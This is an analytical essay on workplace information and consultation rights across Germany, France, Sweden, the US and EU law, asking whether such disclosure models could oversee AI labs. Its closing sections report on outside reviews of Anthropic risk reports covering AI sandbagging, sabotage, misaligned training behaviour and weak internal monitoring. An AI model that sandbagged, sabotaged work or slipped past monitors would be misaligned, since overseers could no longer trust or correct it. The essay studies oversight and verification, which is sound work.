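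This is one first-instance decision in urgent proceedings, and it depends heavily on the private accounts. If the manufacturer had bought company accounts with logs it could read, as in the insurer's case, no. 6 would very probably have applied. The ruling also leaves the weaker rights in place. Section 90 does not depend on monitoring, so an employer that plans to introduce ChatGPT into its working procedures may still have to inform and consult the council, even if it does not pay for the tool.

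Still, the case shows that the veto is only loosely related to what people worry about in AI. Staff at a medical manufacturer might paste confidential data into a chatbot or rely on a wrong answer about a device. Private accounts arguably make both more likely, because the employer sees less, but their use also removes the veto, the council's strongest right. An employer therefore needs consent to buy a well-managed system with proper logs but not to let staff use their own accounts.

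### Other countries' rules

Germany is unusual in giving works councils a veto over monitoring technology. Directive 2002/14/EC sets the general minimum in the EU. Each country chooses whether to apply it to companies with at least 50 employees or sites with at least 20. Employers must inform representatives about the business's recent and likely development, and must inform and consult them about employment prospects and decisions likely to change work organisation substantially. The information must come early enough for representatives to study it and prepare. For decisions on work organisation, the two sides must talk with the aim of reaching agreement, but they need not reach one.

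The directive does not mention technology, so it covers an AI system only if the system threatens jobs or substantially changes how people work. The insurer's assistant would probably be covered, but a tool for summarising meetings might not be.

French law is more explicit. In companies with at least 50 employees, the employer must consult the elected social and economic committee about introducing new technologies. The committee normally has one month to give its opinion, or two if it appoints an expert, and the law counts silence as a negative opinion. The committee has no veto, so the employer may then proceed whatever the opinion. But the committee can delay a system, because courts can suspend a project that starts before the consultation is over. The employer must also consult the committee about the company's strategy and its effects on jobs and skills, every year unless a company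 agreement sets a longer interval of up to three years. This strategy consultation is a good starting point for a union that wants to learn about AI plans before anyone chooses a product.

In Sweden, unions hold these rights. The 1976 Codetermination Act requires an employer with a collective agreement to negotiate with the union before deciding on any important change to the business or to union members' working conditions. The union can take the matter from local to national negotiations. The employer normally has to wait for those talks to end, but it makes the final decision. Despite its name, the Act mostly gives unions consultation rights in the sense used here, plus a narrow veto over some uses of contractors.

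Sweden's information duty is wider than most. The employer must keep the union continuously informed about production, finances and personnel policy, whether or not a particular project is planned. It must also let the union inspect the accounts and other documents as far as needed to protect its members' interests. A Swedish union could therefore follow a company's use of AI as it grows, which suits repeatedly updated technology better than a single consultation before launch.

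American employers have no general legal duty to inform employees about new technology. They must bargain in good faith with a union that represents their workers, and the Supreme Court and the National Labor Relations Board have interpreted this duty to include giving the union information it requests that is relevant to bargaining. Unions easily meet this test for facts about their own members' pay and working conditions, but must show why they need any other information. So a union could ask how an AI tool measures its members' output, but would find it harder to get the risk assessment for a product the company sells.

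Most American workers cannot use this right, because only about 6 per cent of private-sector employees belong to a union. Most leading labs are American, so the people who decide when to release a model usually work in the country where staff have the weakest claim to be told about it.

### Duties written for AI and algorithms

Article 26(7) of the EU's AI Act requires employers to inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before using a high-risk AI system at work. High-risk employment systems include those that select job applicants, allocate tasks according to people's behaviour or personal traits, evaluate performance, or influence promotion or dismissal. The insurer's call-scoring software probably qualifies, but the assistant that drafts letters probably does not unless the insurer also uses it to evaluate the handlers.

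Article 26(7) of the AI Act requires the employer to tell people that they will be subject to the system, but not to explain the criteria or hear an opinion. The supplier must give the employer much more, including instructions that describe the system's accuracy and known risks, but the article does not require the employer to pass these on. A German works council could ask for them under its national rights, which the Act leaves intact. In a country with weaker rights, staff might receive only a single notice.

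The duty has also been delayed. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, most high-risk rules were to start on 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and under the compromise that Parliament and Council negotiators reached in May 2026, the rules for employment systems start on 2 December 2027.

Much workplace software will fall outside the AI Act's rules. Stan (2026), in *The AI Act may not reach most workplace surveillance*, cites an OECD survey which found that 67 per cent of American firms use software to sanction workers, compared with 4 per cent in Europe, and says most of these tools are not AI. Software that docks pay after three late arrivals, for example, needs no machine learning. Data protection law covers some of these cases, but Aloisi and De Stefano point out that a system can comply with it and still impose unreasonable targets or unfair shifts.

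The Platform Work Directive is much more demanding but covers a smaller group, people who find work through apps such as delivery and ride-hailing services. Platforms must tell these workers and their representatives which automated systems they use, what data and actions the systems monitor, what kinds of decisions they take, and which factors matter most. Platforms must also explain the grounds for suspending an account or refusing payment. Representatives receive the detailed version before the platform introduces or changes a system, and again whenever they ask.

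The directive also requires platforms to evaluate, at least every two years, how their automated decisions affect workers. Platforms must involve the workers' representatives in the evaluation and send them the results. This is the closest these laws come to requiring periodic reports on an algorithm for the people it affects. Workers can also have a human review a significant decision and can contest it, and the information can help them make their case.

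These rights depend on national laws, and member states had until 2 December 2026 to pass those laws. On that day the Commission was still urging governments to adopt the directive "swiftly, fully and effectively" (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*, 2026). The safeguards apply only to platform work (European Parliament research service briefing, EPRS, 2026), so an ordinary warehouse could use similar software to assign shifts without owing its staff the same explanation.

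The planned Quality Jobs Act could narrow that gap. Its aims include making automated decisions more transparent and protecting employees from excessive monitoring, according to the European Commission's *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026). Aloisi and De Stefano want it to go further by requiring risk assessments before and during a system's use and the suspension of harmful systems.

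The Commission had not yet proposed the Act at the start of December 2026. On 1 December, 800 workers rallied outside its headquarters ahead of the proposal, mainly over subcontracting, according to the building workers' federation EFBWW. The Slovak news site Teraz.sk's *Odborári žiadajú EK prepracovať zákon o kvalitných pracovných miestach* (2026) gives 15 December as the expected date and reports in its headline that unions are already asking the Commission to rework the text. Angene's *The EU Quality Jobs Act* (2026) noted that in August it was still undecided whether the package would be a single directive. Parliament and the member states' governments must still agree on the Act, and if it is a directive, each country will then need time to pass its own law. Employees may not receive any information under it until about 2030.

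### Risks to people outside the company

All these laws are based on the employment relationship, which limits what representatives can ask. A German employer must discuss a plan's effects on "the employees". A Swedish union can inspect documents to protect its members' interests, and an American union's request for information must be linked to bargaining. None of these laws gives representatives a general right to ask whether the company's product is safe for others.

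Environmental protection in Germany is a partial exception. Works councils have a duty to promote it, and employers must tell them about inspections and any conditions the authorities impose. But the Act limits environmental protection to the establishment's own buildings, equipment, working methods and so on. The council at a chemical plant can ask about the filter on the chimney, but has a much weaker claim to know whether the pesticide harms bees once a farmer has bought it. At an AI lab, the equivalent of the filter would be the server room's cooling system.

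However, the German rules would apply broadly to a lab's internal deployments. Suppose an American lab has an office in Munich with an elected works council, and wants its engineers there to use a new internal model that writes and tests code. The council should hear about this at the planning stage because it is a working procedure that uses AI. If the system logs the engineers' work, the lab also needs the council's consent. SB 53 would not entitle these engineers to any report on the model.

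Some of the information the council could ask for also matters to safety. Charnock and colleagues want labs to disclose how much of the work on their training pipelines a human expert still reviews. The amount of review also determines what the engineers in Munich do each day, so the council could reasonably request this figure for their part of the work. It would find it harder to obtain the lab's tests for sabotage or deception, because these concern what the model might do to its successors or the public, and only indirectly anyone's job.

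Releasing the model to customers is even further removed from the council's rights. A large enough German company would have an economic committee, which could ask about the release as part of the production and marketing plans. The committee would hear about expected sales and staffing, and perhaps about the risk of expensive lawsuits. Claims handlers and data workers could use such rights only against their own employers. The Philadelphia police have no employment relationship with Anthropic, so they could not have used any of these laws to ask what its models were doing on their website.

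## Do employers give the information on time?

Employers usually give the information eventually, but often after making the decision it concerns. Most of the evidence comes from European Works Councils (EWCs), in which employee representatives from several European countries meet the managers of a multinational. The company must inform and consult its EWC on cross-border matters, but the EWC has no veto. The experience of EWCs is therefore a fair guide to how an AI lab might treat a body with similar rights.

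### What council members report

The largest survey of EWC members dates from 2018 and is described in *EBR und SEBR Umfrage 2018* (De Spiegelaere and Jagodziński, 2020). The European Trade Union Institute, the research centre of Europe's main union confederation, counted 1,115 EWCs and similar bodies with about 18,000 members. It had contacts in 505 of these bodies and invited 5,099 people to take part. It received replies from 1,635 people in 365 bodies. The researchers weighted the replies by country, industry and type of council so that groups whose members replied more readily would not count for more than their share.

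A response rate of about a third is decent for a survey of this kind, but weighting cannot correct every bias. Members with a grievance may have been more likely to reply, and 84 per cent of respondents belonged to a union. The 1,635 replies cover only 365 companies, because four or five people replied from each body on average.

Only about a quarter of members said that information and consultation were generally timely, according to Böckler Impuls' *Mehr Rechte nötig* (2022), an article from a German research foundation close to the unions. About 20 per cent said consultation took place before the final decision, 44 per cent after the decision but before the company carried it out, 19 per cent while the company was carrying it out, and almost 10 per cent afterwards.

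Among members, 78 per cent found their meetings effective for information, 52 per cent for consultation and only 23 per cent for influencing decisions. The highest share, 86 per cent, found them effective for making contact with members from other countries. In *Is there more than coffee for European Works Councils*, De Spiegelaere and Jagodzinski (2020) wrote that, to exaggerate slightly, coffee with foreign colleagues mattered more than the conversation with management. They meant this partly as a complaint, but they also saw a benefit, because a company finds it harder to play two factories off against each other when their representatives can phone each other. Members were somewhat more satisfied than in a survey about ten years earlier.

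The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document Evaluation* (2018) reports a much more favourable figure. In a consultancy's study for the Commission, 76 per cent of the employee representatives said that information arrived in good time. But only 26 per cent of those interviewed said that management had consulted their EWC before deciding on a restructuring. The evaluation also cites a KU Leuven study partly funded by the employers' federation BusinessEurope. In it, 72 per cent of managers said that their EWC heard about a restructuring before the company carried it out, but after the strategic decision was final.

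The managers' figure is the most persuasive of these because managers had no obvious reason to make themselves look late. It also suggests how the other figures could both reflect honest answers. A manager may well consider three months' notice of a factory closure early, while a council that hoped to keep the factory open will consider it late. A law for AI labs would face the same ambiguity. A report published a week before a model's release is early for customers who want to prepare, but probably too late for anyone who wants to stop the release.

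### Why managers' behaviour matters most

Some EWCs get much more out of their rights than others. De Spiegelaere (2021), in *When are European Works Councils informed and consulted*, used the 2018 survey to find out why. He tested the influence of the company's business, its management, the employees' organisation and the relationship between the two sides, controlling for country and industry. Böckler Impuls reports that the management variables were clearly the most important, both in how much they explained and in the size of their effects.

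EWCs did better when the managers who make the decisions came to the meetings and looked for solutions together with the workforce, and worse when the two sides were hostile. Employee representatives could improve matters by keeping in touch between meetings and coordinating with local works councils, but they could not make the decision-makers attend. In the survey, only 67 per cent of members said the managers they met had real power to decide.

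The same people rated both their managers and their own influence, which weakens the finding somewhat. A member who dislikes management may give low marks on every question. Cause and effect could also run the other way, since senior managers may be more willing to attend a council that is already useful to them. Still, a meeting plausibly achieves little if nobody present can change the plan.

If the finding is correct, an information right that depends on goodwill works best in the companies that need it least. A lab that takes outside criticism seriously would send its head of safety to the meeting with a draft decision, while one that doesn't could send someone from public relations with a summary of a decision already taken, and might still comply with a loosely written law. De Spiegelaere points out that EWC members have little leverage because they cannot call a strike. He suggests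 that legislators require a formal EWC opinion before companies take certain measures, and that they punish violations more severely.

Data on national works councils and workplace union bodies also suggest that good relations are not enough. In *What Do Workers Want*, Addison and Teixeira (2018) analysed a 2013 survey of employee representatives across the EU. Representatives were less likely, by as much as 20 to 30 percentage points, to want more involvement in decisions if management kept them satisfactorily informed or asked for their opinion on major personnel decisions. But trust in management did not make up for poor dialogue. The shortfall appeared in every type of workplace they studied, and they trace it partly to the quality and timing of information. Because they had data for only one year, they could not test whether better information would have reduced the demand for involvement.

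### What employers report

Employers describe EWCs much more favourably. HR Policy Global, a group for personnel executives at large companies, surveyed 96 respondents while the EU was preparing to change the law. 94 per cent of companies said their EWC had become increasingly effective, and 2 per cent said it had become less so. 70 per cent called their EWC constructive or very constructive. HR Policy Global wrote that the survey would help to "amplify the employer voice" against the planned changes, so the group was not a neutral pollster. The unions' own research centre was not neutral either.

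The two surveys conflict less than their headlines suggest. The employers described change over time, whereas the union institute's figures on timing and influence describe the situation at the time of the survey. A council can improve every year and still hear about most decisions too late. The union institute's researchers also found some improvement.

The two sides can also mean different things by "effective". In the KU Leuven study, 77 per cent of managers said EWCs helped them with matters such as resolving conflicts, explaining their practices and winning support for their initiatives. An EWC could do all of this without changing any decisions. Most employer representatives from newly established EWCs told the European Commission's consultants that consultation had not changed their decisions or how they made them.

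HR Policy Global also cites the small number of legal disputes as a sign that EWCs work well. Only 5 per cent of its companies had felt they needed a legal judgment on the law's definitions. But in the 2018 survey, 15.7 per cent of members reported a serious conflict with management in the previous three years, and only 16 per cent of those conflicts went to court. The most common reason for not suing was that the issue was too minor (36 per cent), but 26 per cent feared the consequences and 17 per cent lacked the resources. The small number of cases therefore partly reflects satisfaction and partly the difficulty of suing an employer.

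Neither side's survey checks the answers against dates in company documents, such as the date a board approved a plan and the date the council first received it. A statute requiring labs to record both dates would settle most arguments about timing at little cost.

### AI under another name in Germany

Employers can also tell a works council about new software on time but leave out the part it would want to know about. In *AI-Augmented Human Resource Management*, Kalff and Simbeck (2026) studied how German companies use AI in personnel work. They conducted 14 interviews with experts, software developers, personnel managers and campaigners, held three group discussions with works council representatives and their advisers, and surveyed 410 personnel managers.

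Kalff and Simbeck report that people use the term "AI" as it suits them. Vendors emphasise it to attract customers, but companies may play down the AI in personnel software to avoid scrutiny from works councils. They don't say how often this happens, and a union-linked foundation paid for the research.

The new label should make little legal difference, because the works council's right to be told about planned systems and its veto over monitoring don't depend on the word "AI". But it could matter a good deal in practice, because a council told only about "an update to the planning software" may not think to ask for the outside expert it can have when assessing AI.

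A consultant to works councils told Kalff and Simbeck that global companies increasingly transfer personnel functions to foreign affiliates or service centres when they want to avoid negotiating with the council over sensitive AI analysis. A lab with offices in several countries could similarly deploy an internal model first where staff have the fewest rights.

Avoiding the law can sometimes benefit workers. One developer of shift-planning software deliberately kept personal data out of its forecasts to spare customers the stricter rules on data protection and codetermination. Those rules led to a less intrusive product without anyone having to enforce them.

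Sometimes an employer cannot inform the council about AI because it doesn't know that staff are using it on their own devices. In the survey, 183 of the 410 personnel managers reported informal use of AI tools, regardless of company policy.

### French courts suspend AI tools

Since February 2025, French courts have suspended several AI tools because employers had not properly consulted the elected social and economic committee. That month, a court in Nanterre ruled against a company that had presented a set of AI applications to its committee in January 2024. The committee repeatedly asked the company to consult it, then sued. Management opened a consultation only after the committee sued, according to the legal journal Semaine sociale Lamy (2025).

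The company argued that the tools were still in a pilot phase. The court disagreed because staff had been using some of them for several months, which it treated as the start of the actual rollout (law firm CMS, *Intelligence artificielle*). The court suspended the project until the consultation was over and ordered the company to make a payment, as the law firm Ogletree reports. By then 13 months had passed since the first presentation, enough time for an AI lab to release and replace a model.

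The ruling matters for labs because they also introduce models in stages, often starting with their own staff. If a trial never counts as deployment, a lab can delay its report by extending the trial. The ruling did not settle how small a trial must be to be exempt from the duty. Mondaq's *Employers anticipate the need for prior consultation* therefore advises employers to be careful even with trials.

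Other employers have argued that their tool was not new technology. According to the journalists' union SNJ, the publisher Infopro Digital said this about generative AI and added that the tools would not affect jobs or the organisation of work. In July 2025 a court in Créteil rejected both arguments and ordered the company to switch off all its generative AI tools until it had finished consulting, or pay €1,000 a day. The court also awarded €5,000 in damages.

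The same argument succeeded in part for the broadcaster France Télévisions. It had consulted its committee in 2022 about a chatbot that answers staff questions on personnel matters. In 2025 it replaced the chatbot's language software with a large language model, the technology behind ChatGPT. In the Tribunal judiciaire de Paris' *Ordonnance de référé rendue le 02 septembre 2025* (2025), the judge found that the new version mostly added topics and documents, and that the committee had not shown any new function likely to affect staff. The broadcaster therefore did not have to consult again. This ruling is sensible for a personnel chatbot, but the same approach would leave a serious gap in a law about frontier AI, because a lab could put a far more capable model behind a familiar product and call it an update.

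The judge did order a consultation about the broadcaster's other tool, a secure generative AI platform. About 800 employees had been using it since the second quarter of 2024, but the committee learned only in February 2025 that all employees would get it. France Télévisions argued that nobody had to use it and that it protected company data, since staff were already visiting AI websites from their work computers. Grégoire Loiseau, a law professor writing for CMS, criticises the order because the judge admitted that the platform's effects were not yet known. He thinks a committee should have to identify a foreseeable risk first, and that suspending a tool makes sense only if the company can still change it in response to the committee's opinion.

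Requiring a committee to prove risk is a problem because the employer usually has the evidence. A case against the software company CS Group shows how a committee can get some of it. In September 2025 management told the committee, purely for information, that it would replace its skills-tracking software with two new tools. The committee asked to be consulted, and management refused. In court the company argued that the old software had used AI too, and the judge largely accepted that the new tools did little more.

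In the Tribunal judiciaire de Nanterre's *Ordonnance de référé rendue le 29 janvier 2026* (2026), the minutes of the September meeting were the decisive evidence. Management had said at that meeting that the tools would cover all staff instead of two business units, that managers would encourage their use, and that the data would feed into annual appraisals. The judge ordered a consultation and suspended the tools. The committee had obtained, through its right to information alone, the facts it needed to enforce its stronger right to consultation.

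But committees sometimes lose, as in February 2026, when a Paris court decided that an employer did not have to consult about Copilot 365, Microsoft's AI assistant (CMS's *Copilot 365 n’est pas un projet important*). According to CMS's *Déploiement de l’IA*, judges have tended to favour committees on whether the employer must consult, but less clearly on whether the committee may appoint an expert. All these decisions came from urgent proceedings. They cannot show how common late consultation is, because employers who consult on time do not end up in court.

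### When late information pays

German law relies more on fines, and the fines are small. Under Section 121 of the Works Constitution Act, an employer who informs the works council late, incompletely or falsely about matters such as new technology, business plans or major changes can be fined at most €10,000, whatever the employer's size. Employers who make a major change without trying to reach agreement may also owe compensation to staff who lose out, but not every new system counts as a major change.

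Fines for violating the rights of EWCs vary widely between countries. The European Commission's 2018 evaluation gives maximums of about €7,500 in France, €15,000 in Germany and €187,515 in Spain. The median cost of running an EWC in the KU Leuven study was €60,250 a year, four times the German maximum.

Suppose an insurance group with an annual turnover of €2 billion wants to introduce software that sorts incoming claims in Germany and France. The software keeps no record of what individual employees do, so the German veto does not apply. The software would save €200,000 a month, and proper consultation would delay its launch by two months, so consulting first would cost the group €400,000.

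If the group launches at once and informs the German works council afterwards, the most it can pay under section 121 is €10,000. Even if it were certain to receive that fine, it would still be €390,000 better off. The €15,000 fine for ignoring its EWC would hardly change the sum. In general, late information pays whenever

*savings from launching early > probability of a fine × size of the fine*

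If the maximum fine were instead linked to turnover, at a rate of 0.1 per cent chosen only for this example, it would be €2 million. Launching early would then pay only if the chance of receiving the full fine were below 20 per cent. If the chance were 5 per cent, the expected fine would be €100,000, and the group would still gain €300,000 by ignoring the rules. Higher fines therefore do little to deter employers unless somebody is able and willing to sue.

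Suspension removes the advantage of launching early but adds little punishment beyond legal costs and disruption. If a French court stops the software five months after launch and the consultation then takes two months, the group loses two months of savings, or €400,000, which is what it would have lost by consulting first. A company that nobody sues keeps the whole gain. Suspension deters best when combined with a substantial fine.

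The daily penalties that enforce a suspension can also be small. CS Group faced two penalties of €500 a day, each for at most 90 days, for a maximum of €90,000. The insurer would save €600,000 by running its software for those three months, although the committee could go back to court and ask for more in penalties.

A frontier lab would have much more to gain from launching early. If a rival is about to release a similar model, the lab might well expect a two-month delay to cost far more than California's maximum fine of $1 million.

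In November 2025 the EU moved towards larger penalties, at least for EWCs, by adopting *Directive (EU) 2025/2450*. It obliges member states to set dissuasive financial penalties for companies that fail to inform or consult their EWC properly. When setting a fine, national authorities must consider the violation's severity, duration and consequences, and whether it was deliberate. They must also consider the company's annual turnover or make the penalty dissuasive in some other way. The directive does not prescribe a percentage of turnover, so a cautious government could still choose a low one.

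The directive also makes violations easier to prove and to challenge. A European Works Council (EWC) that gives its opinion within a reasonable time is entitled to a reasoned written response before management takes the decision. Companies must pay the EWC's reasonable legal costs, unless the country has another way to ensure that lack of money does not keep the EWC out of court. Unions had also asked for a rule nullifying decisions taken without proper consultation, but the directive does not require one.

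Member states must pass the necessary laws by 1 January 2028 and apply most of them, including the new penalties, from 2 January 2029. Some transitional rules apply from 2 January 2028 so that EWCs can start renegotiating old agreements. The directive covers only EWCs, so it doesn't change the €10,000 maximum in section 121 for Germany's own works councils.

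## Can the recipients understand and verify what they are told?

Recipients can usually learn to understand a disclosure with time, training or a good adviser. Verifying it is harder, because they need access to the organisation's records and systems, and even specialists with that access have no reliable test for some important claims about frontier AI.

The two gaps are separate. Suppose the supplier of the insurer's AI assistant states that 2 per cent of its summaries leave out something important. The claims handlers may not know how the model works, but they can compare 200 summaries with the original files. At the stated rate, they should find about four with important omissions. If they find twelve, the supplier's figure is almost certainly wrong for this insurer, because chance alone would produce twelve or more less than one time in a thousand. Now suppose the supplier also states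 that it never trains its models on customers' files. The members of the works council all understand this statement but have no way to check it.

### Norway's data shop stewards

One of the earliest serious attempts to close the gap in understanding came from Norway. In 1970 the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union decided that it needed its own view of the computer systems that were starting to plan and control production. From 1971 to 1973 it ran a project with the Norwegian Computing Center. The leading researcher was Kristen Nygaard, who had co-created the programming language Simula and worried about what such tools would do to the people whose work they planned.

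The researchers first planned to survey the systems in use and write reports for the union. They came to doubt that reports would change much, so they redefined a "result" as something the union did, centrally or at a plant, because of the project. Groups of metalworkers at several factories, including the arms maker at Kongsberg, then studied their own plants' problems with the researchers' help. Nygaard and his colleague Olav Terje Bergo wrote a textbook on planning and data processing for the groups.

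The metalworkers learned, without having to become programmers, to ask which decisions a system would move from the shop floor to the planning office, what it would record about them, and who would see the records. They also learned to turn the answers into demands for negotiation.

From 1974, Norwegian unions signed local "data agreements" with employers, and in 1975 the national confederations of unions and employers signed a general one. Employers had to tell shop stewards about planned computer systems early and in language that non-specialists could follow. The stewards could see the documentation, and employees could elect a specialist, the data shop steward, to deal with computer systems on their behalf. A 1977 law on the working environment gave employees a right to be informed about the systems used to plan their work and to be trained in them.

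The plain-language rule made the employer, who knew the system, responsible for explaining it, instead of leaving the steward to work it out.

This approach took working hours, courses and several years of researchers' time, much of it at public expense. A specialist steward who spends months learning how planning software works starts to talk like the people who install it, and other members may leave the subject to that one person. Any similar body would share this weakness. The agreements also gave no veto, so a well-informed steward could still lose the argument, or find that the employer had already bought the system from a supplier with no obligations to the union.

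### DEMOS and UTOPIA

Swedish researchers, including Pelle Ehn and Åke Sandberg, took up the Norwegian approach in DEMOS, a project on democratic control and planning at work that ran from 1975 to 1979. They worked with local unions at a newspaper, a locomotive repair shop, a metal factory and a department store. A similar project called DUE followed in Denmark.

The unions in DEMOS formed their own investigation groups instead of relying on seats in management's project teams. A worker on a management team would hear a lot, but mostly after management had defined the problem, and might find it awkward to oppose a plan they had helped produce. An investigation group could work out what the members wanted before negotiating. At the repair shop, for instance, workers studied a planning system built on detailed measurement of their tasks, and the union opposed it.

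The unions got better at criticising systems than at proposing alternatives. Ehn wrote in his 1988 book *Work-Oriented Design of Computer Artifacts* that the technology on the market often left little room to organise work differently, however well the union understood it. A local union could ask for changes to a screen or a routine but could not redesign a supplier's product.

UTOPIA, which ran from 1981 to 1985, tried to get around this by designing new technology. The Nordic Graphic Workers' Union joined researchers in Sweden and Denmark to develop computer tools for laying out newspaper pages and processing images. The computer scientists began with their usual system descriptions and diagrams, which meant little to the typographers. So the team built mock-ups from plywood, paper and cardboard, including a laser printer that was an empty, labelled box. The typographers simulated laying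 out a page while the others changed the "screen" by hand. They could then point out what was wrong, because they were doing their own job instead of reading someone else's description of it.

A Swedish supplier used some of UTOPIA's ideas in a commercial system, and the newspaper Aftonbladet tried it, but the product did not succeed on the market. The journalists' union was not a partner in the project, although journalists also had a stake in who laid out the pages. Within a few years, desktop publishing had replaced much of the typographers' craft anyway.

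Encouragingly for an AI lab, ordinary workers in this history learned to understand complicated systems when somebody paid for their time and explained the systems in terms of their work. The same methods are less useful for verification. A production planning system of the 1970s followed rules that its makers had written down, so a steward with the documentation could in principle trace why it scheduled a job for Tuesday. Nobody wrote down the rules that a large language model follows, so its developers have to study its behaviour by experiment.

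### What works councils find hard about AI

In January 2022 the Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society in Berlin held a three-hour online workshop with 26 German works councillors and trade unionists. *Künstliche Intelligenz und betriebliche Mitbestimmung* (Köhne, von Richthofen and Send, 2023) describes what the participants found difficult. Most of them belonged to an AI network run by the metalworkers' union IG Metall, so they probably knew more about AI than the average councillor. The workshop took place ten months before ChatGPT was released.

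The participants said that councils often lacked technical skills, that AI took a lot of time to study, and that it was frequently unclear what counted as AI. Some doubted that a council needed deep technical knowledge or even a fixed definition of AI. Others feared that a council that handed AI to its IT committee would lose sight of the effects on jobs, much the same risk that Norway's data stewards ran.

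Even a council of computer scientists would face other difficulties. Participants often could not tell whether their company was using AI, or where, because neither employers nor manufacturers were open about it. Employers' reasons for introducing a system were often unclear too. The same system could affect two departments differently and change over time, so a successful trial in one team was limited evidence of how the system would work elsewhere or later. The managers responsible were often abroad, for example in the United States, and had little grasp of what a German council needed.

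The councillors had found some sensible ways around these problems. They asked employers to fill in a short fact sheet for each AI project. When an employer was slow to answer, they used data protection or workplace safety law to get the same facts. Köhne and colleagues also report that participants preferred agreements about process, with repeated evaluation, to agreements that fixed technical details. They also recommended pilot phases, though they knew a pilot can bring in AI "through the back door".

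Kalff and Simbeck reported disguised and unofficial uses of AI in 2026, which give little reason to think the problem has eased.

### Germany's right to an expert

German law addresses the shortage of technical skills by letting works councils bring in outside experts. Normally a council has to show that it needs the expert, and labour courts expect it to try the knowledge available inside the company first. Since 2021, section 80(3) of the Works Constitution Act has presumed this need for AI, so the council no longer has to show it. The employer pays for the expert.

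The council and the employer still have to agree on the expert, what the expert will examine and the cost. If they can't, a labour court decides, which takes time. The Act also does not define AI, although the label matters legally here, so an employer can argue that the software in question is something else. The two sides may avoid such disputes by agreeing on a standing expert, whom the Act also treats as necessary.

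The rule is most useful to smaller councils. At a company like Deutsche Telekom, councillors can specialise in technology full-time. The insurer's council represents 600 employees and is entitled to two full-time members, who also have to deal with shifts, dismissals and the canteen. If an expert charged €1,500 a day, a week's help with the AI assistant would cost the insurer €7,500. The expert could explain the supplier's documentation, design the test with 200 claims files and suggest what the logs should leave out.

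Finding an expert may be harder than paying for one. Participants in the Humboldt workshop said suitable trainers and advisers were hard to find, and they relied heavily on other councils, unions and academics instead.

The expert also has no more access than the council. If the insurer never received the model's safety tests, the expert can only point out that they are missing. Somebody needs access to the lab to learn more.

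### What specialists could establish about Anthropic

METR, an independent evaluator that assessed internal models at four labs in 2026, has had more of that access than almost any other outsider. Its work on Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which the company published in August, illustrates the uses and limits of expertise.

The 186-page public version of the report would not have met the Norwegian standard of plain language. One of its claims is that catastrophic harm from "diffuse sandbagging" would probably be mitigated. Sandbagging means deliberately performing worse than one can, and diffuse sandbagging is spread thinly over many tasks. An interested trade unionist could learn the vocabulary in a few days. A patient outsider can also learn a good deal from the public text. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi picks out an instance of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive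 resources, and a production training run that included misaligned behaviour. But he adds that such a reader has to assume Anthropic did not leave out the worst.

Three METR researchers tested that presumption a little. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

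Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

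The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their skill was the same in both cases, so the difference came entirely from the information they had. With only the public version, an expert could have formed the same overly favourable impression as a layperson.

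A reader with good judgement can expose a weak argument without much special access. Anthropic's February 2026 report argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* noted that the company's view of the models' abilities rested mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. In the executive summary of its original review, METR (2026) criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse answer options. A union official who has run a pay survey might have made the same objections. METR also noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer, about 6 per cent of the sample, as a "no". A reader needs the individual answers as well as the total to notice this.

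METR still accepted the conclusion about risk, but on other grounds, such as its own tests of the model. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone. A body with no tests of its own would have had only that evidence.

### What more access adds

METR's access has grown. The non-public evidence for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) consisted of internal documents, written answers and interviews. When METR reviewed another sabotage report in March 2026, it saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions (METR, 2026). This kind of access is a good way to check whether a lab's account is consistent, but most of the facts still come from the lab.

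In October 2026 Anthropic went further and gave METR's researchers employee-level access to its internal systems, according to *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026). METR then published two documents on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

One dispute was over how Anthropic's public report described the speed-up from AI, which it called significant but short of a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, where Anthropic gave a central estimate just under two and added that the overall factor might plausibly be above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public description was understandable and agreed with the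 central estimate, but it gave a misleading impression of how close the speed-up was to a doubling.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. It also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that even with this level of access, much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together. The public has even less to go on. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers have to take METR's verdict largely on trust.

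The deeper problem is that there is often no agreed test. Writing in a personal capacity, Cotra (2026) says in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. Labs report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on those tests. She thinks talk of outside groups "verifying" and "auditing" labs is premature, because labs do not yet make standardised claims that anyone could clearly confirm or refute.

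Rare behaviour adds a statistical problem. If an inspector reads *n* randomly chosen records and finds no sabotage, the inspector can be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate is below about

*3 / n*

An inspector who reads 3,000 task records and finds no sabotage can rule out sabotage rates above roughly one in 1,000. If the lab states that its models sabotage fewer than one task in a million, confirming this would take about three million clean records, which is more than any group of people can read, and the inspector would have to recognise sabotage every time.

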